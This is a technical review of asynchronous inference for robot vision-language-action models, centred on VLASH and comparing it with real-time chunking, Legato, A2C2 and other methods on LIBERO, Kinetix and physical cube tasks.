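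Merging actions made VLASH up to 2.03 times as fast as the waiting robot with q = 2, and up to 2.67 times as fast with q = 3. If the 2.03-times speedup applied to the 21-second average, the task would take 10.3 seconds. Merging would account for 8.5 of the 10.7 seconds saved, or about four fifths, and removing the pauses would account for the other 2.2. This split is rough because 2.03 is a best result and 21 seconds is an average.

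The two techniques also help each other. The model takes just as long to run when the arm moves faster, so a pause takes up a larger share of the total time. The table shows the control steps needed for 24 original actions.

| Merging factor | Robot that waits | Robot that never stops | Gain from removing the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 24 + 4 = 28 | 24 | 1.17 times |
| q = 2 | 12 + 4 = 16 | 12 | 1.33 times |
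| q = 3 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 8 | 1.50 times |

By this count, merging pairs of actions would alone make a robot that still waits for its model 1.75 times as fast (16 steps instead of 28). Much of the doubling is therefore possible without VLASH, if the waiting robot still succeeds at that speed. The first version doesn't report results for that combination, because only VLASH used merged actions in the cube tests.

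The count also predicts speedups of 2.33 times for VLASH with q = 2 and 3.5 times with q = 3. The measured speedups are lower, at 2.03 and 2.67 times, and the gap is larger at the higher speed. Some parts of a task, such as closing the gripper, don't get shorter, and a fast arm may lag behind its commands or need a second try.

Pauses take up a larger share of the time when chunks are shorter. Chen tested π0.5 on LIBERO with eight actions per chunk and a wait of three steps, so the synchronous robot stood still for 27 per cent of the time at normal speed. Chen's own method keeps the robot moving, sums the actions, and limits the speed to 1.5 times normal. The table shows the average number of control steps per completed task, including the time lost to failures.

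| How the robot ran | Steps per completed task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting, normal speed | 215 | 95.8% |
| Waiting, double speed | 207 | 85.0% |
| Non-stop, normal speed | 167 | 95.0% |
| Non-stop, up to 1.5 times normal speed | 126 | 95.0% |

Here removing the wait made the robot 1.29 times as productive, and moving faster multiplied its productivity by a further 1.28 when the model generated its actions in the same way. Doubling the speed of the robot that waited barely raised its productivity, because it still had to wait and failed more often.

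### Picking, stacking and sorting cubes

Tang and colleagues ran the first version's tests on the two-armed Galaxea R1 Lite robot and the SO-101, a single arm with six joints. π0.5 ran on a laptop with an RTX 4090. In the pick-and-place task, the robot picked up a cube from varying positions and put it into a fixed box. In stacking, it put a blue cube on an orange one, and in sorting, it put the orange cube into the left box and the blue one into the right. Each method had 16 trials per task. In each trial, picking up the object earned one point and finishing the task earned another.

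At normal speed, VLASH scored 94 per cent on average, compared with 89.7 for naive asynchronous inference and 83 for synchronous inference. The team reports that q = 2 preserved the original accuracy and that q = 3 lowered it by 4.7 percentage points, or four or five of the 96 possible points behind each average. The true loss could be anywhere from nothing to about 12 percentage points, so it is unclear whether tripling the speed is safe.

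For the revised version, the team used a laptop with a faster RTX 5090, which cut the delay to two steps. Removing the pauses therefore saves less time, and for a chunk of 24 actions, the upper limit on the resulting speedup falls from 1.17 to 1.08. Each method had 20 trials per task, and the robot could make up to three attempts in a trial. A missed grasp followed by a successful one adds time but doesn't count as a failure, so some of the harm from larger steps may show up in the task times instead of the success rates.

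In the revised tests, the usable factor depended on the task and the model. Stacking worked only up to q = 1.5, probably because the robot has to release one cube squarely on top of another. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 model did poorly at higher factors with every method, so the team reports it only at q = 1. Since the waiting robot had the same trouble, VLASH's prediction of the robot's state can't be the main cause. The cause seems more likely to be the model's actions or the way the arm follows them.

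MIT News wrote that the method "doubled the speed" of activities such as pick-and-place, and that action quantization made tasks two to three times faster but slightly less accurate. Both statements fit the first version's best results, which were speedups of 2.03 and 2.67 times. Most of the doubling came from merging actions, although Live Science's headline credited it to letting robots "think ahead".

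MIT News also wrote that VLASH sorted cubes twice as fast as the other methods, with the same 90 per cent accuracy as the best of them. If this result comes from the revised tests, 90 per cent means 18 successes in 20 trials. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 70 to 97 per cent, so equal scores don't rule out a sizeable difference in reliability.

### Larger steps without stopping

A non-stop robot should cope better with large steps because it is already moving when the next chunk begins. A robot that waits between chunks has to speed up from rest and brake again for every chunk, and merging pairs of actions makes it do so 1.75 times as often.

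But faster movement also widens the gap that VLASH has to correct. With a delay of four steps and q = 3, the arm completes twelve of the original actions while the model computes. VLASH can still add these up, but the model then receives a robot state twelve original steps later than the image. Offset training needs to cover gaps that large, or the model will receive a combination it wasn't trained on. The chunk length also limits q. At q = 6, the 24 actions would become four, which last exactly as long as the delay, so any larger factor would bring the pauses back.

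Chen's results suggest that continuous motion isn't enough. At double speed on one LIBERO group, π0.5 succeeded in 80 of 100 attempts when it waited and 83 when it didn't. On two other groups, SmolVLA succeeded in 66.0 per cent of attempts when it waited and 53.0 per cent when it didn't. Success without waiting rose to 80.5 per cent when Chen replaced the usual random sampling with a single fixed pass, which made successive chunks agree better and shortened the delay. A fast robot evidently needs each new plan to continue smoothly from the last one. VLASH aims for the same continuity by a different method, but Chen didn't test it.

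### What motors and fingers can follow

Following the same path q times as fast takes q² times the acceleration, so doubling the speed takes four times the acceleration and tripling it takes nine. At some point the motors can't supply the force needed, and the arm lags or drifts off the path.

Jing, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *TempoVLA*, measured the effect without using a model. They merged the actions in human demonstrations from LIBERO and replayed them in the simulator. At normal speed, 97.6 per cent of the replays succeeded. This fell to 81.6 per cent at 1.5 times the speed and 67.5 per cent at double speed, although the merged actions added up to almost exactly the same movement.

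The team then trained π0.5 on demonstrations at seven speeds and told it which speed to use. At double speed it succeeded in 89.4 per cent of attempts, far more often than the replays did, presumably because it could correct itself from new images. But it finished only 1.58 times as fast as at normal speed. Jing and colleagues attribute this to extra corrective movements and a controller that couldn't follow such large actions accurately.

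Chen's measurements of LIBERO's simulated arm complicate that explanation. In every direction of travel, the arm's movement stayed proportional to the command up to at least twice the largest normal action. The test didn't cover rotation, but it suggests that something besides arm speed contributes to the failures at double speed.

The gripper is a likely cause. Chen found that its fingers take between 2 and 12 control steps to move, however fast the arm goes. If the arm runs at double speed during a ten-step grasp, it can get about 40 millimetres ahead of the plan, roughly the size of the objects it handles, and pull away before the fingers have closed. Chen's method returns the arm to normal speed while the gripper moves. Without this rule, success on two LIBERO groups fell from 93.5 to 86.0 per cent. The rule mattered most on the Spatial group, where Jing and colleagues' model also did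 worst at double speed.

Merging also cuts corners. Suppose one action moves the gripper 10 millimetres sideways and the next moves it 10 millimetres down. The merged action moves it straight to the end point, passing 7 millimetres from the corner. This is harmless in free air, but beside the rim of a box it can cause a collision. Higher speed also makes a collision harder, since doubling the speed quadruples the energy of the moving arm. Jing and colleagues avoid merging across sharp changes of direction or gripper movements, whereas the formula for VLASH treats every block of actions the same way.

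### When the extra speed pays off

A faster robot that fails more often may still complete more tasks per hour. Chen gives a formula for the success rate at which the higher speed breaks even:

P* = P₁ · F / (T + P₁ · (F − S))

P₁ is the success rate at normal speed, and T is the average length of an attempt at that speed. S and F are the average lengths of successful and failed attempts at the higher speed.

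Suppose a robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time, taking 20 seconds for a success and 60 for a failure. Its average attempt lasts 22 seconds. If it moves twice as fast but a failure still takes 60 seconds, the formula gives a break-even success rate of 82 per cent, so the rate can fall by 13 points before the speed gain is lost. If someone has to come over and reset the scene, and a failure takes 300 seconds at either speed, the break-even rate is 92 per cent. The success rate can then fall by only 3 points, which is less than VLASH's measured loss at q = 3.

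In Chen's tests on the Spatial group, π0.5 completed 26 per cent more tasks in the same time at up to 1.5 times normal speed, but 3 per cent fewer at up to double speed. Faster movement made little difference when objects were travelling at 6 centimetres a second. Chen's method succeeded 47.5 per cent of the time and non-stop running at normal speed 48.3 per cent, and both completed tasks at about the same rate.

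### Earlier uses and changing speed within a task

Speeding up a model's output predates VLASH. *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, from the robot maker Figure, describes a "Sport Mode" for humanoid robots that sort packages. Figure shortens each action chunk by interpolation and plays it at the usual 200 actions a second. This worked up to a 50 per cent speed-up, beyond which the movements became too imprecise and the robots needed frequent resets. It is a little unclear what 50 per cent means, because Figure's example of a 20 per cent speed-up cuts a chunk to 0.8 of its length, which is 1.25 times the speed. Figure thinks the technique works because its actions are so close together. At 200 a second, they are 5 milliseconds apart, so merging two skips little of the path, whereas actions in the VLASH cube tests are 33 milliseconds apart.

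Guo and colleagues cited Figure's technique and tested a simple version that carries out only every second action. For robots that take target positions, this is the same as action quantization with q = 2. This version lowered success by more than 8 per cent on average in simulated tasks. *VOLT* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which robots skipped actions they needed, such as lining up the gripper.

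*DemoSpeedup* therefore speeds up the training recordings instead. A first model, trained at normal speed, generates many possible actions for each moment. Where these agree closely, the task probably needs precision, so the method speeds up that part of the recording less than parts where the actions vary, such as when the arm crosses free space. A second model then learns from the sped-up recordings. Guo and colleagues had a two-armed Galaxea R1 robot pick bags off a conveyor belt, scan them and put them in a basket. With the belt at double speed, training on the sped-up recordings raised successes in 30 trials from 2 to 16 with one type of model and from 7 to 27 with another. They also found that pauses for computation made the faster movements more jittery, which asynchronous inference could help with.

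Jing and colleagues let the speed change during the task. In their test on a physical arm, the general-purpose model GPT-4o set the next speed after every two chunks, based on the scene. The robot succeeded in 96 per cent of 50 trials, compared with 88 per cent at a constant normal speed, and worked 1.21 times as fast. The difference in successes is only four trials, but the approach might suit stacking with VLASH, where the robot could carry the cube at q = 2 and slow down to place it.

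## Other ways to keep a robot moving while its model computes

In asynchronous inference, the model plans from a position the robot has already left. VLASH fixes this problem, but other groups started from different ones, such as the jump when the robot switches between chunks, the lack of corrections within a chunk, or the delay itself. Many of their methods change how the model generates actions.

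### Generating actions from noise

π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.6 all generate actions by **flow matching**. The model starts with a chunk of random numbers and changes them in a few steps until they form a usable movement. At each step, the network outputs a direction, v, which gives the change needed in every number. With n steps, the rule is:

A^(τ+1/n) = A^τ + (1/n) · v(A^τ, o, τ)

A^τ is the unfinished chunk and o is the observation. The progress variable τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished actions).

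In training, the developer mixes recorded actions with random noise, and the network learns to output the difference between the two. Suppose the random value for one action is 4 millimetres and the recorded action is 14. The difference is 10, so each of five steps adds 2 to bring the value from 4 to 14.

Different starting noise can lead to a different movement. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) give the example of an old chunk that passes above an obstacle and a new one that passes below it. A robot that switches halfway has to change direction violently, and one that averages the two routes heads for the obstacle between them.

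### Steering the new chunk to fit the old one

Real-time chunking (RTC), which Black and colleagues published in June 2025, prevents such jumps without retraining. When the model starts computing, the actions the robot will carry out during the delay are already set. RTC freezes these as the beginning of the new chunk and steers the model towards a continuation that fits them, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph.

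The steering happens at every generation step. RTC first estimates the finished chunk by following the current direction to the end:

Â = A^τ + (1 − τ) · v

It then compares this estimate with the old chunk, Y, and corrects the direction:

v_steered = v + λ · Jᵀ · W · (Y − Â)

W contains a weight for each action, and λ sets the strength of the correction. J describes how the estimate changes when the unfinished numbers change. The team capped λ at 5 because a stronger correction made the chunks diverge when the model used only a few steps.

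With H = 50, K = 25 and a delay of five steps, the first five actions have a weight of 1. The next 20 also overlap with the old chunk, but the robot can still change them, so their weights fall from 0.88 to almost 0. The last 25 have no counterpart in the old chunk, so their weight is 0. The middle weights matter because a few frozen actions are often not enough to keep the model on the same route.

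The term with J takes the most computation. Every action in the chunk can influence the others inside the network, so RTC has to trace each error back through the network to find which numbers to change. This process, called backpropagation, is otherwise needed only in training. Agouzoul estimates that it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary pass, which triples the computation in each generation step. The model still processes the images only once.

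The table shows published times for one run of the model.

| Model and processor | Source | Ordinary run (ms) | With RTC (ms) | Extra (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RTX 4090 | Black and colleagues | 76 | 97 | 21 |
| π0.5, RTX 4090 | Tang and colleagues | 32.3 | 54.2 | 21.9 |
| π0.5, RTX 5090 | Tang and colleagues | 29.4 | 49.6 | 20.2 |
| π0.5, H100 | Tang and colleagues | 23.2 | 48.4 | 25.2 |
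| SmolVLA, RTX 3090 | Agouzoul | 405.2 | 469.7 | 64.5 |

With π0.5, RTC adds 20 to 25 milliseconds to each model run in all four measurements. The increase looks small beside a 76-millisecond run but doubles a 23-millisecond one, so the relative slowdown grows as the rest of the system gets faster. On the H100, RTC raises the maximum reaction latency from 46.4 to 96.8 milliseconds. Tang and colleagues object that the longer run also makes the model's inputs older by the time the robot uses the new chunk.

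RTC handles varying delays better than VLASH, though. It records recent delays and plans for the longest, whereas a VLASH operator sets one offset in advance. RTC also doesn't need to estimate the robot's future state, because its chunk begins when the image is taken and the frozen actions cover the time until the switch.

### Learning to continue from committed actions

Training-time RTC moves the extra work into fine-tuning. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, the developer picks a random delay of d steps for each training example and leaves the first d recorded actions free of noise. The model learns to generate only the rest, and errors on the first d actions don't count. When the robot is running, the controller supplies the committed actions, also without noise, and the model continues from them without backpropagation.

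Flow matching normally gives the network a single value of τ for the whole chunk. Here the committed actions are finished (τ = 1) while the others are still noisy, so the network must accept a separate value for each action. This is the only change the network needs, and it adds no new weights. In tests with π0.6 on a remote H100, the total delay averaged 108 milliseconds, compared with 135 for the original RTC.

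Training-time RTC is the closest alternative to VLASH. Both methods need fine-tuning, add almost nothing to the running time and leave the image out of date. To describe the robot's movement during the delay, training-time RTC gives the model the committed actions, while VLASH gives it the position those actions lead to. The table applies both methods to the joint from the earlier example, which is at 10.0 degrees and has two target positions left, 11.5 and 12.5 degrees.

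| | Training-time RTC | VLASH |
|---|---|---|
| Robot state given to the model | 10.0° | 12.5° |
| Committed actions given to the model | 11.5°, 12.5° | None |
| New actions in a chunk of 50 | 48 | 50 |
| First new target if the joint continues at 1° per step | 13.5° | 13.5° |

The committed actions contain more information than the final position alone. If the two targets had been 10.5 and 12.5, the joint would be speeding up at the switch instead of slowing down. VLASH would still give the model 12.5, so the model couldn't distinguish the two cases. A model trained with training-time RTC can, which should help it match the joint's speed as well as its position.

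Training-time RTC also avoids the problems of adding actions to a state. It can use torques or velocities without a model of the arm, because it feeds the actions into the network unchanged. In the earlier example of a gripper closing on a 40-millimetre cube, VLASH wrongly estimates that the fingers will be 20 millimetres apart. Training-time RTC gives the model accurate inputs, the measured opening and the command to close, but the model has to learn what will happen next.

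VLASH has the advantage over training-time RTC when delays are long. With a delay of 20 steps, committed actions fill 20 of the 50 places in a training-time RTC chunk, while VLASH can use all 50 for new movement. VLASH can also work without changes to the network.

*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* acknowledges two limits of its method. As with VLASH, the developer has to choose a suitable range of delays. The model also can't take into account the old chunk's later, uncommitted actions. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) addresses the second limit by adding a window of softer guidance after the committed actions.

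The same idea works for models that generate actions as a sequence of tokens, as a chatbot generates text. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) puts the committed actions at the start of the sequence and lets the model continue it. Sequences vary in length, so the method also restricts the choice of tokens to ensure the model finishes a valid chunk in time.

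### Training with masked actions

*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces REMAC, which addresses a mismatch within the chunk. The later actions in a new plan are chosen as if the robot had carried out the first few, but during the delay the robot was still following the old plan.

Like training-time RTC, REMAC draws a random delay for each round of training and ignores errors on the actions that fall within it. The two methods differ mainly in which actions the model learns to continue from. Training-time RTC always uses a person's recorded actions, but a working robot has to continue from the model's own, which are less accurate. REMAC begins with recorded actions and gradually replaces them with the original model's predictions, so the new model learns to recover from mistakes like those it will encounter. Generating those predictions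 adds computation to training.

While the robot is running, REMAC starts generating from the unused part of the old chunk instead of from pure noise, and it keeps the committed actions fixed. Wang and colleagues report that this adds no delay.

They also credit part of REMAC's success to a second training objective, which compares the correction the original model needs to match the recording with the correction the new model makes. As written, however, the original model's output appears in both corrections and cancels out, leaving an objective identical to the first. It is therefore unclear why adding it would help, beyond giving the first objective more weight.

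### Blending old and new movements

Temporal smoothing is much simpler. The controller lets the model finish its new chunk, then mixes it with what remains of the old one over the next few steps. For each step, the command is:

a = w · a_old + (1 − w) · a_new

The weight w falls from near 1 to 0. In the earlier example, the gripper is at the 110-millimetre mark. The old plan continues to 112, 114, 116 and 118, while the new, slower plan goes to 106, 107, 108 and 109. With weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on the old plan, the gripper moves to 110.8, 111.2, 111.2 and 110.8. It drifts back instead of jerking back by 4 millimetres.

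Blending the old and new plans needs no training and takes almost no computation, but the robot follows the new plan a few steps late. Blending also doesn't resolve disagreements between the plans, so if they pass an obstacle on opposite sides, the blended path can lead straight into it. Temporal ensembling, a related technique, averages every available prediction for each step. When Black and colleagues added 100 milliseconds of delay to a physical robot, averaging made the arms oscillate so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

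Legato does the blending while the model is still generating the chunk. Liu, Yu and colleagues designed it to stop robots from switching between equally good plans (*Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies*, 2026). In one bowl-stacking run with RTC, the robot kept alternating between two bowls and between its left and right arms. RTC steers a model that never learned to continue an earlier plan, and the team argues that the model should learn to do this.

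Legato gives each action a weight, ω, which is 1 during the delay and then falls gradually to 0. Before every generation step, it mixes the unfinished chunk with the old one according to these weights. When the team tried mixing only once, at the start, the committed actions drifted from their correct values as generation went on.

Repeated mixing would disrupt an ordinary flow-matching model. In the earlier example, the noise was 4 and the action 14. With a weight of 0.5, the mixture starts at 9 and should reach 14 in five steps of 1. The first step takes it to 10, but the next mixing moves it halfway to 14, to 12. The model would then be working on a number closer to 14 than any it was trained on at that stage.

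Legato therefore trains the model to compensate for the mixing. In the same example, the first step subtracts 3, taking the number from 9 to 6, and mixing it with 14 brings it to 10, exactly where it should be. The model learns to aim for:

v_target = (1 − n · ω · (1 − τ)) · (A − ε)

Here A is the recorded action, ε is the noise and n is the number of generation steps. Training also varies the delay and the length over which ω falls, and the model receives the weights as an extra input, so one model can handle different delays.

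The mixing takes hardly any computation and no backpropagation. However, the target depends on n, so a model trained for five steps may not work well with a different number of steps. In the team's tests, the version that receives the weights moved unstably when it generated a chunk in one step. Liu and colleagues also warn that too much training of this kind can make a robot less reactive. A model that follows its old plan closely is slower to abandon it when a new image requires a different one.

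### Correcting each action from the newest image

Unlike these methods, A2C2 uses images that arrive after the large model has started computing. It does this with a small additional network that runs at every control step, which Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) call a correction head in *Leave No Observation Behind*. If someone nudges a cube while the robot is reaching for it, the large model's plan stays the same, but the small network can adjust the remaining actions one by one.

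The network receives the newest image and robot state, the action planned for the present step, and that action's place in the chunk. For language-guided tasks, it also receives the instruction and some of the large model's internal features. It outputs a correction, which the controller adds to the planned action:

a_executed = a_planned + Δa

To train the small network, the team first runs the finished large model on the recordings and stores the chunks it generates. The small network then learns the difference between each planned action and what the person did at that moment, while the large model stays unchanged. The training data pairs each recorded moment with plans of different ages, so the network learns to correct both new and old plans.

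The correction network had 310,000 parameters for the Kinetix tasks and 32 million for LIBERO, where the large model was SmolVLA. On an RTX 3090, Agouzoul measured 7.3 milliseconds per correction, which fits within a 20-millisecond control step. But over a chunk of 50 actions, the corrections raise the total computation by 75 per cent, more than RTC does with the same model. The small network also has to run at the same time as the large model, which could slow both if they share a graphics card.

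Even the newest image is slightly old because of camera delay. A small network can probably shift a grasp by a few centimetres more easily than it can determine that the robot should pick up a different object, so larger changes still have to wait for the large model.

### Making the delay shorter

A faster model reduces every fault the delay causes. One way to speed up a model is to generate each chunk in fewer steps. Wu and colleagues found that the direction v changes little for most of the process, then turns more sharply near the end. So their method covers the first 70 per cent in one large step and the last 30 per cent in a second, specially trained step.

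This is how they cut a π0.5 run from 61.6 to 22.0 milliseconds. They also timed a five-step run at 36.8 milliseconds. The three times imply a fixed time of about 12 milliseconds, mostly for processing the images and instruction, plus 5 milliseconds per generation step. A single-step version would take about 17 milliseconds, so removing more steps would save little. Over 30 attempts at folding a T-shirt, the two-step method had three fewer successes when combined with Legato and two fewer with temporal smoothing, though differences that small could be chance.

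*FASTER* (Lu et al.) releases the first actions of a chunk before the later ones are ready, so the robot can start responding while the model refines the rest.

Smaller models can also shorten the delay. Tang and colleagues name RDT-2 and DynamicVLA as examples but caution that a small model may handle a narrower range of tasks. The processor and software evidently affect speed at least as much as model size does. SmolVLA has less than a sixth of π0.5's parameters, yet one run took 405 milliseconds in Agouzoul's tests, more than ten times as long as the optimised π0.5 took on an RTX 4090.

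### Running the model when the scene changes

Event-triggered inference changes when the model runs. In *React When You Need To*, from September 2026, the robot normally carries out 45 of its 50 actions before the controller runs the model again. At 30 steps a second, that takes 1.5 seconds. Between runs, a small network checks up to 15 times a second whether the scene has changed enough to justify running the model early.

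The small network uses the VLA's own image encoder to compare features of the current image with those of the image the current plan was based on. For training, the team compared the VLA's planned actions with what a person did in recordings where a hand got in the way or a plate moved. They took a large difference as a sign that something had made the plan unsuitable. The controller runs the VLA again after two high scores in a row and blends the new chunk into the old one by temporal smoothing.

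The two checks take up to about 130 milliseconds and the new run about 170, so the robot can respond in roughly 0.3 seconds if the change comes between runs. Running the model continuously on that processor would give about the same maximum reaction time, but the robot would switch chunks far more often while nothing is happening. However, this approach depends on the small network recognising the changes that matter, and the team collected 200 recordings per task to prepare it.

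While the robot moves, *VLA-Corrector* (2026) also monitors the camera images for signs that the movement is drifting off course. If the drift persists, it cuts the chunk short and has the model plan again.

### Which methods can work with VLASH

The best evidence that VLASH can be combined with other methods is for faster computation. Tang and colleagues measured VLASH's reaction times while using CUDA Graphs and kernel fusion, two techniques that reduce the overhead of running many small calculations on a graphics processor. They also ran VLASH with SmolVLA, so it can work with a smaller model. VLASH should also work with methods that generate actions in fewer steps, because it changes only the model's inputs and training examples. But Wu and colleagues combined their two-step method only with Legato and temporal smoothing, and a developer would have to train the model for VLASH and the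 two-step method together.

A2C2 is the most promising method to combine with VLASH, because it supplies the new images that VLASH lacks. Sendai and colleagues describe it as compatible with asynchronous methods such as RTC. Agouzoul expects it to combine naturally with VLASH but didn't explore such combinations in depth, and there seem to be no published results for the two together. The correction network would probably have to learn from chunks generated by a VLASH model, since these start when the robot switches to them instead of when the image is taken.

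Event-triggered runs and temporal smoothing also look compatible with VLASH, though again no published test has combined them. VLASH can roll the state forward from whenever a run begins, and the controller could still smooth out any small jump that remains. If a run starts early, the old chunk would need enough unused actions to cover the delay.

RTC, training-time RTC, Legato and REMAC are harder to combine with VLASH because they solve much the same problem in a different way. They build the new chunk around the actions the robot carries out during the delay, whereas a VLASH chunk starts after those actions. A VLASH chunk overlaps only with the old chunk's later actions, which RTC or Legato could use as soft guidance. This might stop the robot from switching between two equally good routes. Wang and colleagues say that REMAC works with methods that adjust a chunk during generation, such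 as RTC, but that isn't evidence that it works with VLASH, which changes where the chunk starts.

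## How VLASH compares in tests by its authors and by others

Researchers have tested VLASH mostly on two simulated benchmarks, Kinetix and LIBERO, and a delay can do far more harm in Kinetix. The machines in Kinetix move in a two-dimensional world that keeps changing while the model computes. Lu and colleagues credit the set of twelve Kinetix tasks to the developers of RTC, and consider it suitable for testing delays because the motion is fast and the actions are forces. In LIBERO, an arm with seven joints handles objects that stay still until it touches them. The benchmark's 40 tasks fall into four groups called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

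### Results from the VLASH team

On Kinetix, Tang and colleagues found that VLASH succeeded in 81.7 per cent of attempts at a delay of four steps, against 51.2 per cent for naive asynchronous inference. They ran 12,288 attempts per method, so chance can't explain the gap. RTC's performance dropped quickly as the delay grew. VLASH also stayed close to the synchronous result when the machine carried out more actions from each chunk. That synchronous result is an ideal, because the team set its delay to zero, as if the world stopped while the model computed.

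The Kinetix tests use a small network rather than a VLA. Agouzoul, who used the same type of network, gives its size as about 310,000 parameters, roughly a ten-thousandth of π0.5. It receives 679 numbers describing the scene instead of camera images, so it can't rely on images over the robot's state, a tendency that offset training has to correct in π0.5. The Kinetix results are good evidence that planning from a predicted state helps when things move fast, but they provide no evidence that a large model will learn to do it.

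The first version's comparison also left out A2C2, which was already public, and training-time RTC, which appeared the following month.

On LIBERO, the team tested real VLAs and compared VLASH only with synchronous inference. The robot carried out five actions from each chunk at 30 steps a second. The results for a four-step delay come from the first version of the paper.

| Delay (steps) | π0.5: success | π0.5: steps per task | π0.5: time (s) | SmolVLA: success | SmolVLA: time (s) |
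|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (robot waits) | 96.8% | 156.0 | 8.4 | 79.0% | 8.8 |
| 1 | 97.2% | 153.9 | 7.2 | 77.1% | 7.5 |
| 2 | 97.1% | 157.6 | 6.4 | 78.1% | 6.5 |
| 3 | 94.6% | 167.3 | 5.7 | 79.1% | 6.5 |
| 4 | 93.1% | 176.7 | 5.8 | 76.1% | 6.7 |

The success rates for the task groups all fit 480 attempts per group, or 1,920 per row. With that many attempts, differences of less than about 1 point for π0.5 or about 2.6 points for SmolVLA could be chance. π0.5 therefore did as well with delays of one or two steps as when the robot waited, and slightly but clearly worse with three or four. SmolVLA shows no clear trend.

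The team calculated the times from the number of steps and the length of any remaining pause. A delay of four steps was no faster than three because, although it removed the last 3 milliseconds of pause per chunk, the robot needed nine more steps to finish a task.

On the laptop in this test, the settings that kept the full success rate left pauses of 36 or 70 milliseconds, and the only setting without a pause lowered the success rate by 3.7 points. A faster computer avoids this trade-off. *FlashVLA* (Li, Tang and Liu, 2026) reports that π0.5 runs in 45.8 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 and 37.0 on an RTX 5090 with two camera images. Both times fit within two steps, a delay at which VLASH kept its full success rate.

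Tang and Liu also co-wrote the VLASH paper, so *FlashVLA* isn't an independent test, and its LIBERO figures for VLASH match those of the first version. But it adds results on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks. With a one-step delay, VLASH succeeded in 86.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 86.0 for synchronous inference and 90.6 for FlashVLA, the paper's new method. FlashVLA keeps several chunks in progress at different stages of refinement. Each pass through the network refines all of them by one stage and finishes one, so the robot doesn't have to wait for ten passes per chunk. FlashVLA scored 90.5 per cent even without a delay, so its lead over VLASH on these tasks evidently has little to do with how the two methods handle delay.

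### Where the later state came from

In both simulations, the team had better ways to get the later robot state than a physical robot has. On Kinetix, they ran a copy of the simulator ahead, which predicts the ball's position as well as the machine's. It is unclear how much of the predicted scene the team passed to the model. If they included the ball's position, the model had information about the future scene that a robot controller can't get by adding up its own actions.

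On LIBERO, where the controller can't simply add actions to the state, the team's code uses true future states. Agouzoul did the same, citing a comment under issue 10 in the VLASH code repository.

This makes no difference in training, because offset training always takes the later state from a recording. In testing, a simulation has the advantage that it can let the arm finish its committed actions, record where it ended up, and only then have the model plan from that position and an older image. A physical controller must supply the position before the arm gets there.

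The true state can also contain information that an estimate lacks. If the gripper closes on a cube during the delay, the true position of the fingers shows whether the grasp has worked before any image does. An estimate made from the command to close is the same whether the grasp worked or not.

Agouzoul therefore treats his LIBERO scores for VLASH as an upper bound. A similar shortcut made little difference when he tried it on Kinetix, but he doesn't consider this conclusive because the two benchmarks are so different. On LIBERO, the advantage should be small at delays of one to three steps, when the arm has little time to stray from its plan, but could be considerable at 20. Jiang and colleagues also used VLASH's official LIBERO code, so VLASH probably had the same advantage when it scored lower than FutureRTC.

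### Agouzoul's comparison of four methods

Agouzoul published the broadest independent comparison in May 2026, based on his bachelor's thesis. The original implementations of VLASH, RTC, training-time RTC and A2C2 used incompatible software and different base models. He brought all four into two shared codebases, one for each benchmark, so that they would use the same data and networks. He took most settings from the original papers and didn't retune them.

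On Kinetix, he used ten of the twelve tasks because the other two were unstable. He ran 2,048 attempts per task for each setting. Chunks had 16 or 30 actions, compared with eight in the VLASH team's test. With 16 actions and a delay of eight steps, A2C2 still solved more than 90 per cent of the tasks, while the naive method solved fewer than 40 per cent. VLASH did better than both forms of RTC at short delays but worse than A2C2.

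The order was similar with 30 actions and delays of up to 15 steps. A2C2 did best, followed by VLASH trained on short offsets and by training-time RTC. At long delays, the original RTC was barely better than the naive method. Agouzoul suspects that the original RTC's steering, which relies on an approximation, works less well as the committed actions take up more of the chunk.

The LIBERO test used SmolVLA with delays of up to 20 steps and 400 attempts per setting. The table gives approximate success rates. The number after a method's name is the longest delay or offset, in steps, used in its training.

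| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Naive asynchronous | 61% | 10–12% |
| RTC | 75% | 20% |
| Training-time RTC, 4 steps | 57% | 33% |
| Training-time RTC, 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, 4 steps | 57–61% | 49% |
| VLASH, 8 steps | 57–61% | 55% |
| VLASH, 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

A2C2 was about 10 points ahead of the next-best methods at delays of 4 to 15 steps, a gap too large to be due to chance. Its two-point lead over VLASH at 20 steps could easily be due to chance. VLASH with a wide range of offsets hardly declined, even though its images were never newer than the naive method's.

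This stability depends partly on the set-up, because the robot carried out all 50 actions of each chunk. Even with no delay, it was acting on images up to 50 steps old, so another 20 steps matter less than they would to a robot that takes a new image every five actions. The long chunks probably also explain much of the low starting level. Tang and colleagues measured 79 per cent for synchronous SmolVLA with five actions per chunk, though they also fine-tuned it for 30,000 steps rather than 5,000.

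RTC's lead at zero delay is harder to understand. RTC scored 14 points higher than the naive method, although both used the same trained model and, with no delay, there are no committed actions for RTC to preserve. Agouzoul's list of settings gives RTC an execution horizon of 10, while the test description gives 50 for all methods. If the robot did take a new image every ten actions under RTC, that alone could account for the gap. RTC's guidance towards the rest of the old chunk might also have helped.

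### Choosing the range of offsets

Agouzoul also measured how the longest training offset affects success. With chunks of 30 actions on Kinetix, raising the maximum from 4 to 15 steps improved success at delays of six steps or more but lowered it by nearly 10 percentage points at short delays. LIBERO showed the same pattern: the model trained on offsets up to four steps peaked at about 63 per cent with a delay of four, then declined faster than the others.

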